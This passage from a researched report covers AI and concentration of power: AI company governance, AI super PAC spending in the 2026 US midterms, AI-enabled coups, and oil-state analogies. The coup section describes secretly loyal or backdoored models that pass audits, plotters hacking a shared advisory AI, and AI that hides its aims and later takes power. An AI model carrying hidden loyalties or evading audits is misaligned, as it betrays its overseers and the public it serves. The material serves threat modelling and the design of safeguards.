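Each advantage has a drawback. A merged project could alarm China into racing harder and would be a more attractive target for spies. Above all, it would concentrate power. As long as several companies have similar models, no single company can dictate terms to everyone, and outsiders can compare what the companies say about their systems. Forethought tentatively concludes that merging would be a mistake, mainly because of this concentration of power.

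Belfield accepts that his partnership might reduce four frontier projects to one, but replies that rising costs are already limiting the field to a handful of companies. He relies on allies, Congress and the courts to prevent abuse. Intelsat's voting rules would give allies more power to prevent it than a right to be consulted would, but the rules would help less if the United States held a majority of the votes and all the computers.

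### What governments have done

No government has adopted any of these designs. The closest existing arrangement to an allied coalition is Pax Silica, a declaration on secure supply chains for AI, from minerals to chips, that the US State Department launched in December 2025. Japan, South Korea, Britain, Australia, Israel and Singapore were among the first to sign, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined early in 2026. The declaration is not binding, and it does not create a shared laboratory or give members votes. The export controls that Japan and the Netherlands imposed on chipmaking tools have done more than the declaration to hold China back.

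The United States and China have begun talks on AI. After Trump met Xi in September 2026, Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Beijing calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two sides planned another exchange by November. That month, China denounced the new American chip rule as a breach of the presidents' understandings.

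The draft treaty's timetable puts secure lines of communication early, in the second of six stages, and negotiations on training limits in the third. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same, because slowing American progress would also slow the Chinese laboratories that build on it.

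## AI company owners and the 2026 American elections

A few private companies still do most of the work on frontier AI because no coalition of governments is building it. The companies' owners, investors and staff can spend their wealth on politics. The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 were the first in which committees devoted to AI policy spent heavily on races for Congress.

### Who controls the companies

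Some founders hold a much larger fraction of their company's votes than of its shares. Mark Zuckerberg owns roughly an eighth of Meta but has a majority of the votes. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who founded Google, together hold about half the votes in its parent company, Alphabet. Elon Musk controls SpaceX and therefore xAI. Other shareholders can sell their shares but have little chance of replacing the people in charge. At Anthropic, by contrast, a trust whose members own no shares in the company can choose most of its directors. Google and Amazon are among Anthropic's largest investors, although Google is also a competitor.

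OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. Its 2018 charter promised to avoid uses of AGI that would "unduly concentrate power". In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. It capped investors' returns and left the non-profit's board in control. That board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

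In October 2025 OpenAI turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, which must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit, and removed the cap on returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint the directors. Microsoft held about 27%, and staff and other investors held the rest. The foundation can still dismiss the directors, but the events of 2023 suggest that staff and investors could make it very hard to use that power against a popular chief executive.

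Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now competes with it, sued the company in 2024, claiming that it had betrayed its charitable purpose. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to block OpenAI's restructuring, which went ahead while Musk's suit was still pending. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had more effect, as OpenAI dropped a plan to end the non-profit's control entirely after talks with them.

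### Two networks of donors

AI donors spent mainly through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Super PACs must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), but many have an affiliated non-profit that does not have to report its own. A donor can stay anonymous by giving to the non-profit, which passes the money to the super PAC.

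Leading the Future, a political network launched in August 2025, wants a single federal framework for AI in place of stricter state laws. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a database built from FEC filings, lists $25 million each from the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. Together they gave $75 million of the $80.8 million that the network's committees raised. In April the network had claimed more than $140 million for itself and its affiliates, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), so the filings cover only part of the claimed total.

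A rival network, Public First, supports stronger regulation and defends the states' right to pass their own laws. *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (Scripps News) reports that its non-profit, Public First Action, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) says Anthropic stipulated that its money could not be used on elections. This condition has limited effect, because Anthropic's donation still frees other donors' money for campaigns.

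Dario Amodei and five of his colleagues at Anthropic also gave $3.2 million to the network's main super PAC, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). But most of the network's election money has no publicly named donor. About four-fifths of what Public First's Democratic and Republican arms had raised by the end of September came from Public First Action, according to the same tracker. In May the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog, accused two of Leading the Future's committees of using shell companies to hide whom they were paying (*AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026)). By late October, the Leading the Future network had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

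The companies say they are independent of both networks. But according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026), OpenAI's global policy chief reportedly helped conceive Leading the Future, and the venture capital firm that provided much of its money holds a large stake in OpenAI.

### What they spent, and who won

NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent more than $63 million, by its own count, and that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. Federal filings show lower totals. Citation Needed reports that Leading the Future's network spent $37.3 million for or against federal candidates, and Transformer's figures for Public First's two arms add up to $26.4 million. Some of the difference went to state races and other committees. For example, Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on the Florida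 governor's race, and Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, a California state senator running for Congress.

| Race | Main spending by the two networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th House district, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: $8.2 million against Alex Bores. Public First: $15.0 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $4.1 million to $5.2 million for Darline Graham (Republican), depending on the count | Graham lost |
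| Florida's 25th House district | Leading the Future: over $300,000 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat). Public First: $857,000 for Scott Singer (Republican) | Moskowitz won |
| North Carolina's 4th House district, Democratic primary | Public First: $1.6 million for Valerie Foushee | Foushee won narrowly |
| Colorado's 8th House district | Public First: $599,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Manny Rutinel (Democrat) won |

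The New York race was the most direct contest between the networks. Bores, a state legislator, wrote the RAISE Act, which sets safety requirements for frontier developers in New York. He was not close to leading the race when Leading the Future made him its first target in November 2025. In *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, Weigel (2025) thought the attack had helped him. Bores lost in June 2026, although Public First, which supported him, had spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future.

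Defeating Bores also hurt Leading the Future. OpenAI staff objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million. In October Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic funder, said he would not give again. Employees had more influence over Brockman's donation than in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, where OpenAI staff signed a brief but did not change their employer's deal with the military.

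Most of the ads said little about AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one ad that praised a Utah Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA" and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future's committees paid for both. Such ads suited a network that wanted friends in each party, but they also make its candidates' victories poor evidence of whether voters agreed with it on AI.

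Both networks spent most of their money in primaries. According to Sledge, just 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October. Public hostility was probably one reason. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. Leading the Future spent more on Graham than on any other general-election candidate, but Graham lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points two years earlier. Two Republicans it had backed in competitive House races, in Montana and North Carolina, also lost.

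Musk alone spent more than $445 million on the elections, nearly four times as much as the two AI networks combined. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that about $224 million of that supported Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won almost every statewide race. They also report that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million in all, mainly to Republicans.

### Does spending buy votes or policy?

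Forty-one of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future backed won, with two races still undecided when Bloomberg counted. Ten of the 17 Public First backed won. These records are better evidence of how the networks chose candidates than of what their money did, because a network can raise its win rate by backing candidates who would have won anyway. Many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* points out that the network spent $747,550 on Chris Gober, the Texan "MAGA warrior", who won his primary without a run-off.

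Political scientists have found that campaign spending usually changes few votes. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments and found that the average effect of campaign contact on voters' choice of candidate in general elections was about zero. Most voters already know which party they prefer. Persuasion seemed more possible in primaries, where the candidates all belong to the same party and voters know less about them. This fits the strategy of Leading the Future, which told TechCrunch that it concentrated on primaries because money did more there to make candidates known and shape their approach to AI, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.

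Evidence that donations change how legislators vote is mixed. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) reviewed about 40 studies of donations and votes in Congress. In three out of four cases, donations had no statistically significant effect or appeared to have the opposite effect to the one donors wanted. There is, however, experimental evidence that donors get better access to senior officials. Kalla and Broockman (2016) had a political group ask 191 congressional offices for meetings. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend when the request revealed that the people coming were donors.

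Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) studied 1,779 policy questions and concluded that the views of affluent Americans had a substantial effect on what the government did, while those of average citizens had almost none. Critics reanalysed the same data and found that the rich and the middle class agreed on about nine questions in ten. When they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time, which is an advantage but far from complete control. The data also leave out questions that pollsters never ask because nobody in Congress dares to raise them.

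This kind of deterrence is probably the most valuable thing a super PAC can buy. If the $8 million spent against Bores persuaded a dozen other legislators not to write a bill like his, the money was well spent, but no study of votes would detect the effect. A critic of the industry told WIRED that Leading the Future had tried to deter legislators in this way (Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*). After the election, however, the threat was less convincing. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear angry voters much more than AI donors. Byron Donalds, the Republican whom Leading the Future helped elect governor of Florida, ended up supporting state AI rules that its donors opposed.

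### The fight over state laws

The policy that Leading the Future's donors most clearly wanted was federal pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state ones. Their side had tried and failed to get it before they set up the network. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the provision in July by 99 votes to 1. An attempt to add a similar measure to that year's defence bill also failed.

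A president cannot repeal a state law, but in December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act the same month. In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that included pre-emption of state AI laws. Leading the Future's non-profit, Build American AI, urged Congress to adopt it, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered*. The president, technology companies and congressional leaders were pressing for legislation again in June (Radio Free's *New Website Tracks AI Dark Money Campaign Spending* (2026)).

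By the November election Congress had not passed it, and the networks were still fighting over it. The donors had a sympathetic president, a Republican Congress and tens of millions of dollars, but they did not get what they wanted. Public First also helped elect Wiener and Rutinel, who had both written state AI laws, to Congress. Bores will not be in Congress, but the RAISE Act still takes effect on 1 January 2027.

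The donors have done better at stopping laws than at passing them. In 2024 Andreessen and Horowitz's firm paid for a website to warn Californians that SB 1047, Wiener's bill to require safety tests of powerful models, would let China take the lead in AI. The governor, who also had his own objections, vetoed the bill. The next year Wiener introduced a milder bill, which became law, so the companies delayed and weakened regulation but did not prevent it.

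The federal system makes bills even easier to block. A bill must pass both chambers and usually needs the votes of 60 of the 100 senators, and the president can then veto it. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, reminded opponents after the election that regulation could not pass without those 60 votes. A federal law pre-empting state AI rules faces the same obstacle. As long as neither side can reach 60, states can continue to regulate AI and there will be no comprehensive federal law. This gives Public First part of what it wants, and more than it gives Leading the Future.

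### Influence without elections

AI companies have cheaper ways of reaching the government. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* lists gifts of $1 million each to Trump's inauguration fund from Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta. It also lists personal gifts of the same size from executives including Altman. Several of Trump's senior technology officials came from the industry. Sriram Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen and Horowitz's firm, and Michael Kratsios had been a managing director at Scale AI, which sells AI services to the Pentagon.

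The same article argues that companies have used the fear of losing to China to win support for whatever they want. OpenAI's submission to the Trump administration on AI policy mentioned China more than 30 times and cited the race in support of every request, including faster data-centre construction and looser copyright rules. Anthropic has used the race to argue for stricter chip controls, and Nvidia has used it to argue for looser ones. Transformer acknowledges its own interest, since its main funder has close links to Anthropic.

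The effect of the gifts and appointments is hard to determine. An administration that already wanted rapid growth in AI would probably have hired people from the industry without any donations. But when Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China in December 2025, the Nvidia chief executive's direct access to him probably mattered more than any congressional race could have. The Brockmans gave $25 million to Leading the Future and the same amount to Trump's own super PAC, according to The Nation's *Crypto, AI, and AIPAC Super PACs Are Spending in Lockstep Against Progressives*.

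### Rivals in the market, allies in politics

If a single company dominated AI, its owners could use the profits and the public's dependence on its models to gain political power. No single company has come to dominate the models themselves. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* counts 47 developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding in April 2026, up from nine in January 2024. Over the same period, prices adjusted for quality fell by nearly 80%. The OECD also found that the models offering the best performance at a given price come from eight developers, up from two three years earlier, and that a model usually keeps that position for only a few months.

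Chips and cloud computing are much more concentrated. Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processors, and three companies had 74% of the cloud market. Those figures are from 2023, but the OECD expects the underlying risks to grow. A company that owns data centres, builds models and sells software can favour its own products at each stage. It can also give large customers early access to a powerful model and keep it from their smaller competitors.

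Competition between AI companies limits what each can charge or demand, but it does not stop their owners from wanting the same things from government. Every AI developer gains from quick permits for data centres and low taxes on capital. Six rivals in the AI industry signed the White House Accord together. Neither of the two super PAC networks wants to stop AI development, and they supported some of the same candidates, including Kevin Hern in the Oklahoma Senate race and, according to Guardrails Alliance and Transformer, Alexandra Mealer in a Texas House primary.

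Their quarrel over regulation is still real. Public First gave politicians who angered Leading the Future a source of money, and its attacks and counter-attacks made AI policy more visible to voters. Anthropic's critics suspect that the company also wants rules that would benefit its business (Citation Needed's *Public First*). Even if they are right, its interests conflict with those of Leading the Future's donors on the most important bill either side cares about.

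### Oligarchy or ordinary lobbying?

The economist Paul Krugman believes that the United States was already an oligarchy when AI arrived. In *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, Krugman (2026) writes that wealth is far more concentrated than in the Gilded Age of the late nineteenth century, and that this helps the rich keep taxes low and regulation weak. He expects AI to do more damage in such a country than it would have done in 1950s America, unless it provokes a backlash against the rich. Bores used similar language when he blamed AI "oligarchs" for his defeat.

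The opposing view is that the AI industry is doing what banks, oil companies and trade unions have long done. The cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, spent $166 million in the same elections, more than both AI networks combined. AI donors disagreed with one another, lost their most expensive general-election race and failed to get their main bill through Congress. It is hard to call the industry unaccountable when voters can defeat its candidates and its own employees can make its leading donor withdraw $25 million.

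Both descriptions can be true, depending on how oligarchy is defined. Musk, Andreessen and Zuckerberg are rich enough to be oligarchs in Jeffrey Winters's sense, which is compatible with free elections. The midterms are much weaker evidence of oligarchy in the sense of rule by people who no longer have to answer to anyone else. Still, voters rejected only candidates. Zuckerberg has as many votes at Meta as before the elections, and Musk can afford to spend another $445 million in 2028.

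Public anger does not automatically become law. The new Democratic majority in the House can call AI executives to testify and demand their companies' documents. To pass a law regulating those companies, it will need 60 votes in the Senate and the signature of a president whose campaigns many of the companies' owners helped fund.

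## A small group using AI to seize a state

In 2026, AI donors had to persuade voters, legislators and sometimes their own employees, and they often failed. People who seize a state by force can ignore voters, but they have always needed soldiers to obey them and officials to run the country afterwards. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could do most of the work of these soldiers and officials, which could let a few people, or even one, take over an established democracy.

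The argument assumes AI far more capable than any model on sale in late 2026. It would outperform the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and could operate robots good enough to replace soldiers. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that many researchers and company leaders thought such AI could plausibly arrive within five or ten years, though opinions differed widely.

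### Why the number of people matters

A plot can fail if someone it depends on refuses to help. Suppose it needs 1,000 people, and each has an independent 1% chance of refusing. The chance that all of them help is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. If AI did most of the work and the plot needed only 20 people, the chance would be about 82%.

These figures overstate the protection that comes from needing many people to comply, because people do not decide independently. They hear the same news, answer to the same commanders and watch what their colleagues do. Suppose that half the time everyone believes the plot has already succeeded and nobody refuses, and the other half of the time each person has a 2% chance of refusing. The average refusal rate is still 1%, but the chance that all 1,000 comply is now about 50%.

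A leader can also replace people who refuse. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy both refused and left office, and the next official in line obeyed. But the refusals caused a public outcry, and Nixon resigned within ten months. A refusal may do more good by alerting other people than by stopping the order.

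Copies of one AI model are less independent than people. If one copy obeys an illegal order, the others probably will too, so replacing 1,000 soldiers with 1,000 copies would leave close to one decision about whether to obey. This similarity could also help a government under attack, because if the model reliably refused such orders, every copy would refuse them.

### What decides whether a coup succeeds

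Coups were common in the twentieth century. Forethought counts more than 200 successful ones between 1950 and 2010, using a dataset by the political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne. The dataset lists 457 attempts, so about half succeeded. That rate is a poor guide to how a randomly chosen plot would do, because people who expected to fail mostly did not try.

Some coups have succeeded with only a few battalions because the rest of the army stayed out of the way. The political scientist Naunihal Singh interviewed people who had taken part in coups in Ghana. In *Seizing Power* (2014), he argues that officers want above all to avoid fighting one another, so they side with whoever they expect to win. Plotters therefore try to capture the radio station early and announce that they have already won.

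In a mature democracy, the same reasoning protects the government. Soldiers expect one another to stay loyal, so hardly anyone attempts a coup. AI could upset those expectations even if every soldier were human. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most officers rely on the same AI system for strategic advice. The plotters hack it and use it to tell all of them at once that the coup has broad support and cannot be stopped. Officers who used several competing systems would be harder to fool.

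### Three ways AI could help plotters

The most overt method is to deploy AI that obeys one leader. A president might demand that military robots obey the commander-in-chief, which sounds reasonable because soldiers do too. If the developers trained the robots to follow both the law and the president without specifying which takes priority, the robots might carry out an illegal order. A war or other emergency would leave less time to find such flaws. Loyal AI could also replace the civil servants who now delay, leak or refuse improper orders, and it could monitor opponents and selectively prosecute them.

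A second method is to hide the loyalty. A secretly loyal system would behave normally in tests and in daily use but favour one person or group when it mattered. Company executives are in the best position to arrange this, although a foreign spy, an official or a senior employee might also try. Forethought thinks it would be very hard to build a secret loyalty into a prominent model now, because it takes a lot of technical work and colleagues would probably notice. If AI systems did the research, an executive could tell them to build the loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on to the one after. The company might eventually sell one of these later systems to the army.

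The third method is to keep the strongest AI for oneself. Scenarios such as *AI 2027* usually imagine whole companies or countries pulling ahead, but a few people inside a company could too. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) imagines an executive and a few trusted researchers using their company's next model without restrictions or effective oversight. They could ask it for political strategy, propaganda or ways to break into government computers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a cyberattack can give the attacker control of enemy weapons that a bomb would only destroy.

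Someone with exclusive access might also build weapons in secret. Today, raising a private army takes many people and a long time, so a government would notice. Forethought imagines a company that has automated its own factories and can switch them from making general-purpose robots to making small military drones. Unlike the first two routes, this one is possible even if the state has not handed any of its work to AI.

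| Method | Who could best use it | Must the state already depend on AI? | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI openly loyal to one leader | Heads of state, senior officers | Yes | Divided command, AI that refuses illegal orders |
| Hidden loyalties | Company executives, possibly foreign spies | Yes | Audits of training, several suppliers |
| Exclusive access | Company executives, senior officials | No | Wider access, records of use |

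The methods can reinforce one another. An executive whose AI researchers obey every order can use them to build hidden loyalties into models, and a secretly loyal model can give full help to the person it serves while performing badly for everyone else.

### Experiments on hidden loyalties

Evan Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that hidden behaviour in language models can survive safety training, and that training against it sometimes makes a model better at concealing it. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested one such behaviour, loyalty to a particular person.

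Researchers trained open-weight models of three sizes to favour one politician by encouraging extreme acts in narrow circumstances, and to behave normally otherwise. Each model encouraged such acts in about 70% of new conversations that met the conditions. The rate was at most 2.5% when the circumstances were wrong and at most 1% when the politician was someone else.

Lamerton and Roger then tried to detect the loyalty without examining the models' internal workings. They used five questioning techniques and collected 30 responses for each combination of technique, model and level of auditor knowledge. None of the techniques worked unless the auditor knew which politician the model favoured, and even then detection rates ranged from zero to 17%.

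An automated auditing program could not reliably tell the altered models from the originals either. When the researchers gave it full details of the loyalty, the altered models behaved loyally in 40% to 50% of its audits, but the smallest original model gave responses that looked loyal in 70%. An auditor who knows what to look for may therefore wrongly flag a model that was never trained to be loyal.

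Checking the training data worked better. A separate AI model read samples of the training conversations and identified harmful ones even when they made up only about 3% of the data, though less precisely than when they were more common. In earlier auditing experiments that Lamerton and Roger describe, direct questions also failed to reveal a hidden objective under realistic conditions, while tools that examine a model's internal workings could recover it.

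The models in this experiment were far weaker than frontier ones, and their loyalty consisted of giving dangerous advice in a narrow setting. They did not make plans lasting months or pass the loyalty on to a successor model. The results support the narrower claim that someone who can only ask a model questions may miss a hidden loyalty. They also suggest that a dishonest executive would try to keep auditors away from the training data.

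A plotter without a secretly loyal model would need help from an ordinary one. It is hard to test whether that model would refuse, because many steps in a plot look innocent. Lobbying is legal, and engineers look for software flaws in order to fix them. The plotter could also spread the requests over many sessions. Forethought therefore wants developers to train their models to refuse, and also to keep records of how people use the models and review those records later.

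### Taking power without a coup

Hadshar and Davidson both think wealth and control of information matter, but Hadshar gives them more weight. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she describes a possible future in which the United States still holds elections. Small groups within the parties choose candidates with the help of AI systems that favour the big technology companies. Hardly anyone has a job, so candidates compete over what the state will hand out, and voters have lost the bargaining power their work once gave them. A few people decide foreign policy and investment, and influence what everyone else believes.

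Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, published by 80,000 Hours, describes a fictional company, Apex AI, that automates AI research in 2029. The US government, afraid of China, puts all American AI development under a council. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. By 2032 AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. When the president proposes blocking a merger between Apex and another leading company, the council's models predict economic collapse and a Chinese victory. Citizens get similar answers from their own AI advisers, most of which come from the same two companies. The proposal fails, and Apex never needs a majority on the council because it controls what the other members know.

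This kind of takeover would be harder to recognise than a coup, because no one would seize power on a single day. AI donors' defeats in 2026 are evidence that it has not happened yet. Such a takeover would become more plausible if most people came to rely on one or two companies' models for political information.

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, also leaves a small group in power in one of its two endings. A fictional American company called OpenBrain holds 20% of the world's compute, and the government prepares to transfer rivals' data centres to it if necessary, which would raise its share to 50%. In one ending, AI escapes human control. In the other, the government partly nationalises the technology in time, and an oversight committee that includes OpenBrain's chief executive ends up in charge.

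The committee's members discuss whether their AI should serve everyone equally, only Americans, or a compromise among their own views. They also discuss whether anything should restrain the committee. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (2025), a later essay from the same project, calls this concentration of power a "less-than-desirable" part of the ending. A committee like this is much closer to an oligarchy than to the autocracy of one person ruling after a coup. Its members could restrain one another as long as they were divided, but nobody outside could overrule them. Plan A, the project's later proposal, would instead spread development across "multiple companies across multiple countries", according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

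### Rivals, human soldiers and slow armies

Plotters would face others with powerful AI. *AI 2027* assumes that one American company, OpenBrain, dominates, but AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) notes that several were competing for the lead at the start of 2026. It imagines two rivals only a month behind OpenBrain. Such competitors could warn the government about a suspicious system and lend it AI capable of investigating that system. Anthropic and OpenAI were close enough in late 2026 to do this for each other's models.

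Forethought agrees that a single project would be much more dangerous than several. But it expects the number of frontier developers to fall, because costs are rising, automated research may favour the leader, and a government might merge the companies. A short lead would also matter more if growth sped up, since a company whose capacity doubled every month would have twice as much as a rival one month behind. Competition between companies also offers little protection against a president who can give orders to all of them.

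Another objection is that armies still consist of people. Forethought replies that plotters might need only a small automated force, just as past coups have needed only a few battalions. That comparison seems weak, because a few battalions succeeded when other soldiers accepted the result, and soldiers in a country with no history of coups have less reason to accept it. Plotters with a small automated force would still have to defeat a large human army or convince it that resistance was pointless, unless their weapons were far better than anyone else's.

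Armies also tend to buy new technology slowly. When 80,000 Hours raised this with Hadshar, she answered that the Manhattan Project took only four or five years. She also worries about the slowness itself, because an army with little experience of checking AI might hold back for years and then adopt it in a rush. The Pentagon's use of Claude in operations against Iran, while its dispute with Anthropic over autonomous weapons was still unresolved, partly supports her view. But a model that analyses intelligence is very different from a robot army, and generals have reasons to resist machines that would replace them.

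Plotters might also fear that their AI would turn on them. An obviously unreliable system would probably deter them, but one that hid its aims would not. Forethought thinks such a system could help carry out a coup and later take power for itself.

### Can AI learn to refuse a coup?

Developers could train AI to obey the law and refuse to help with coups. This would preserve some of the protection that soldiers and officials now provide because they can refuse orders. But someone still has to decide what the law means, which is hardest in a constitutional crisis, when a president, a court and a legislature disagree.

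Forethought finds a danger in each obvious way to settle what an AI's rules mean. If the AI follows the intentions of the people who wrote the rules, those people could have intentions that the text doesn't reveal. If it always defers to a court or committee, that body could order a coup. If it interprets the rules itself, someone may find an unexpected loophole. Forethought recommends testing models on a huge range of unlikely and controversial cases, which would expose many mistakes but would not settle who has final say over what the rules mean.

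Training models to obey the law also fails as a safeguard if the law is inadequate. Some steps towards a coup, such as giving a model a hidden loyalty, may be legal, so developers would have to prohibit them separately. Training also doesn't protect against an executive who can get a version of the model without it. Company staff already use some models with few safety restrictions for research, and access to those would need strict controls.

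### Assessing the safeguards

Many of the other proposals would make plotters depend once more on people who might refuse. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* suggests requiring several independent authorisations before military AI can take extreme actions. If five officials must approve an order, and each independently refuses an illegal one half the time, all five will approve an illegal order about 3% of the time. But the requirement offers little protection if the president can appoint five loyal friends. Having different institutions appoint the officials would be more useful than requiring more approvals from one office.

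For the armed forces, Forethought also suggests human-controlled remote off-switches and perhaps a ban on autonomous weapons firing on citizens at home. It wants governments to buy military AI from several suppliers, so that one company's hidden loyalties could not affect every weapon. This would fail if all the suppliers used the same company's AI to design their products. A government would have to check both who owns its suppliers and which models they use.

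AI companies could have separate teams control different stages of development and several people review all the code. They could also store a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places, which would reveal any later change to its weights. The fingerprint would not expose a loyalty added during training, so auditors would also need to see the data and code. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* says a national project should have a plan for dealing with an internal power grab, and a team that measures risks separately from the people who manage them.

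Forethought proposes letting employees, auditors and legislators from all major parties use powerful models that are too dangerous to release, to prevent exclusive access. Sharing these models more widely makes it harder for one person to gain an overwhelming advantage, but it also gives thieves and terrorists more opportunities. Forethought recommends giving defenders access to hacking capabilities first so that they can repair important systems. It would keep weapons research more tightly restricted, with several government bodies overseeing it.

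The main weakness of these safeguards is that the people most able to seize power are often the people who could remove them. Forethought replies that many of these people might be opportunists who would act only if they got an easy chance. It also argues that a government cannot change a supplier's terms of service by itself. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed the limits of that argument, because the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI instead. Contract terms can restrain a government only if every capable supplier insists on them or the law requires them.

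A safeguard against one group can also strengthen another. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that more government oversight of AI companies could make it easier for officials to seize power, and that talk of power grabs might encourage people to attempt one before their rivals do. Oversight is less risky if the legislature and courts share it with the president. Transparency is safer still, because it gives many people information without giving any of them control of the AI systems.

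Audits are the safeguard closest to being in place. The six companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to have outside auditors by the end of 2026. To find a hidden loyalty, those auditors would need access to training data and the models' internal workings. They would also need to be able to report their findings to someone other than the executives who hired them.

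## Oil states and governments that do not need their citizens' work

Even without a coup, a government could ignore its citizens more easily if it replaced its soldiers and officials with AI, or if it no longer needed its citizens' taxes. Some oil states have barely needed those taxes for decades, and several writers on AI use these states to predict how rulers would behave if machines produced most of a country's income.

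### The rentier state

In economics, a rent is income beyond what it costs to supply something, such as the difference between the price of a barrel of oil and the cost of pumping it. Hussein Mahdavy gave "rentier state" its modern meaning in 1970, applying it to states that receive large rents from foreign people, companies or governments. Hazem Beblawi later narrowed it to states that collect the rents directly and where few people work to produce them. Oil and copper exporters can fit this definition, but coffee exporters usually do not, because coffee farming employs many people and the money goes to private sellers first.

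Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) describes three ways that oil could keep a government authoritarian. The government can keep taxes low, spend generously on its supporters and stop independent groups from forming, so that fewer people demand a say. It can also pay for more soldiers and secret police. And a country can get rich on oil without developing an educated, specialised workforce, whose members would be better able to organise and bargain. Once they had oil, rulers in Kuwait and Qatar became less accountable to merchants.

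The tax explanation holds only if taxpayers demand representation, as they did in early modern England and France. Ross quotes John Waterbury, a Middle East specialist, who doubts that they do so everywhere. Waterbury argues that heavy taxes in the Middle East caused revolts but little pressure for democracy.

### From oil to AI

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that AGI would give governments and companies the incentives of an oil state. At present, they write, powerful organisations invest in people because people produce taxes and profits and can threaten those in charge by voting or rebelling. That is why governments build schools and technology companies offer their engineers stock options and free laundry. If AI did the work more cheaply, rulers and employers would get much less in return for looking after people.

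In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine accept the common reply that parents will still want human teachers, but they question who would pay for them. A government that doesn't need educated workers has less reason to fund schools, and parents without wages cannot fund them either.

They expect the effect to be stronger than that of oil. Oil may run out, which gives Saudi Arabia a reason to develop other industries, while AI keeps improving. They suggest watching for a change in where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's.

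*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues more broadly that economies, cultures and states serve people's interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mainly because these systems cannot function without human work. If AI gradually replaced that work, the systems could drift away from what people want without anyone plotting to seize power. People's loss of influence in one area would lead to losses in others. For instance, companies that replaced their workers would have more money to influence the law, and could use it to make replacing workers easier.

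Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that a small group would necessarily stay in charge. A company whose managers checked every decision could lose out to one that let AI decide, and governments would face similar pressure from rival states. Owners and presidents might keep their titles while understanding little of what AI systems did in their name.

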